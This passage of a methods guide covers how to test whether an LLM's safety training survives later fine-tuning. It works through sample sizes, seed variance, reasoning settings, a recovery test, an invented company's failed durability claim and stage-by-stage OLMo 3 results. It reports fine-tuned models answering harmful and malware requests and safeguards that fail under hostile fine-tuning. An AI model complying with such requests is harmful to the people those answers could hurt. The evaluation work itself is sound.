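$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.01)^2} \approx 765.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With 440 prompts, the size of the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, the company would detect the rise only about 57% of the time.

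Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number, because only the prompts whose result changes carry information about the difference. Let $\psi$ be the share that change in either direction and $\delta$ the difference in ASR, here 0.02. Then approximately

$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\bigr)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

| Pattern of change | Newly harmful | Newly safe | Prompts needed |
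|---|---|---|---|
| Old failures all remain | 2.0% | 0% | 390 |
| Half of the old failures disappear | 2.5% | 0.5% | 585 |
| Old and new failures are unrelated | 2.97% | 0.97% | 770 |

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by up to half if a model keeps failing on the same ones, but not at all if it fails on different ones at random. The company can't know the pattern in advance, so 1,000 prompts is a reasonable choice. It would learn less from 200 prompts with five answers each, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

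The calculation covers only one comparison. If nothing had changed and the company made twelve independent comparisons at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It should therefore name its main comparisons in advance and confirm any surprising result with new prompts.

### Repeated runs and changed settings

Testing on a thousand prompts gives a precise score for one checkpoint, but another training run on the same data may produce a different model. To measure how much such runs differ, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. Including the runs on self-written answers, this gave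 150 checkpoints.

Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the Llama model answered 73% or 82% of the harmful requests after four passes over Dolly, depending on the seed. A researcher who ran the experiment once with an ineffective defence and once without it could have seen a nine-point improvement from the difference in seeds alone.

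Part of that spread came from randomness in the answers, which also affects repeated tests of a single model. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a hateful request on one attempt and complied on another. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, increased average harmfulness for the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing all the generation settings a user can change.

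For many recent models, those settings include whether the model reasons before it answers. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched off and on. Without any change to the weights, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model. Researchers who measured safety with reasoning off before the later training and on afterwards would wrongly attribute that difference to the training.

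A provider's service can distort the result in the other direction. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, it was less harmful than the original, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards around the training or the answers. Partway through, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten test questions on that subject, and the researchers left those questions out.

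Safeguards meant to survive hostile fine-tuning need to be tested under even more varied conditions. In the case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and others found that small changes to the test set-up could overturn claims of durability, and cautioned against relying too heavily on such safeguards. A safeguard's designers may unintentionally test it under the conditions it handles best, so someone else should choose at least some of the settings.

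The invented company runs the three stages with five seeds. The final ASRs are 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3%, 2.9% and 6.0%, an average of 3.0%. Two more runs with the stages in reverse order end at 2.2% and 2.7%. If the company had trained only one model, it would probably have missed the 6.0% result.

### A recovery test for the worst run

In the run that ended at 6.0%, the model gave harmful answers to 30 of the 100 malware requests. The company chose this category because it looked worst, which may be partly chance, so it writes 300 new malware requests and finds that the model gives harmful answers to 27% of them. It then trains the model on ten refusals from other categories, testing it after every second update, and does the same with the comparison model.

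| | Safety-trained model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to malware requests before recovery | 27% | 71% |
| Updates needed to reach 27% | 0 | 8 |
| Updates needed to reach 3% | 4 | 20 |

Starting from the same rate of 27%, the safety-trained model needs 4 updates and the comparison model needs 12. This is some evidence that part of the earlier safety training survived. Comparing 4 updates with the comparison model's full 20 would be unfair, because the safety-trained model starts with a lower rate. Over-refusal rises from 5% to 8% during the recovery, so the model has also become slightly more cautious in general. None of these results is evidence for the company's claim.

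### The verdict

The table combines the five runs in the main order. The last two columns describe the safety-trained model.

| Checkpoint | Average ASR, safety-trained | Worst run | Average ASR, comparison | Over-refusal | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 1.0% | 1.0% | 62% | 9% | 99% |
| After emails | 2.0% | 2.7% | 64% | 6% | 99% |
| After pharmacy | 4.0% | 6.0% | 66% | 4% | 98% |
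| After code | 3.0% | 6.0% | 65% | 5% | 98% |

The claim fails. After the pharmacy stage, even the average ASR is above the 3% limit. The worst run is at 6.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.7% to 7.7%, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the result. In that run, the model also gives harmful answers to 27% of malware requests, above the 10% limit for a category. Over-refusal and coherence stay within bounds, so neither blanket refusal nor a broken model has distorted the ASR.

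The persistence share at the end is (97 − 35) / (99 − 35), or 97%. Most of the safety gain survived, but harmful answers tripled, from 1% to 3%.

The company can now either test every customer's finished model before deployment, or add safety examples to the customers' data and run the experiment again. The second option changes the claim to one about later training that includes safety examples. It also needs new test prompts, because the company will have designed the fix with failures on the old ones in mind. All five runs started from the same safety-trained checkpoint, so a claim about the safety training method in general would require repeating that training too.

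### Stage-by-stage results for released models

When a developer releases intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can run part of this test. Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on two sets of harmful requests. Its developers had trained two branches from the same base model, an Instruct branch and a Think branch that reasons at length. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of unsafe final answers.

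| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Comparing the base model with the finished ones would show only a large improvement. The middle rows show that the Instruct model had a lower unsafe rate two stages before its release, and that its rate on AILuminate then doubled. Preference optimisation raised the rate in both branches. The SORRY-Bench change from 3.0% to 3.9% could easily be noise, since it amounts to about four of 440 requests. The unsafe rate also does not measure over-refusal, and each checkpoint comes from a single training run.

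A table like this would help readers judge the decisions developers make between stages. The safety evaluation for Apertus 1.5 covers harmful requests, bias and over-refusal, and includes manual tests in five languages. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* also describes an extra stage of 117 steps on prompts from an English safety dataset. The developers left this stage out of the released 70-billion-weight model because it lowered scores, mainly in maths. They later traced the drop to an inconsistent configuration of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Refusal rates with and without the stage would show whether leaving it out made the model less safe, and by how much.

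For a closed model, only the developer can make such a table, but the developer can publish the numbers without releasing the checkpoints. *How I Aligned Your Model* offers a usable format, with one row per training checkpoint and a 95% interval for every score. The paper also reports the final checkpoint of each run instead of the one that did best in validation.

### Cost, and what to keep on a small budget

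The invented experiment has seven runs for each of the two models, or 25,200 weight updates in total. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in a study of fairly small models cost about $200. At that price, the later training would cost about $500. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so 42 such jobs through a commercial service would cost between about $730 and $1,600. Training models with hundreds of billions of weights would cost far more.

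Testing is a large part of the work. The full tests at the ends of stages produce 63,000 answers, and the early tests of the safety-trained model produce another 56,700. A judge has to grade them all, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

A company with less money can drop the recovery test first, because the result doesn't change how safe the deployed model is. It can also omit the comparison model if its claim concerns only the final ASR, though it then can't report a persistence share. Next, it can drop the reversed order and most of the early tests, but two early tests per stage are worth keeping because they could reveal a temporary collapse.

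The test should keep repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh five runs of one model against single runs of five models, and for a claim about one model, five runs of that model are clearly better. The test should also keep the skill scores and the measures of over-refusal and coherence, since they take little extra work.

With three runs of the safety-trained model, three tests per stage, and 300 harmful and 100 harmless requests per test, the company would need 10,800 answers, less than a tenth of the original number, but its estimates would be less precise. Three harmful answers out of 300 give an ASR of 1% with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 2.9%, just inside the company's limit. With five harmful answers, the upper end would be 3.8%, and the company would need more prompts to decide.
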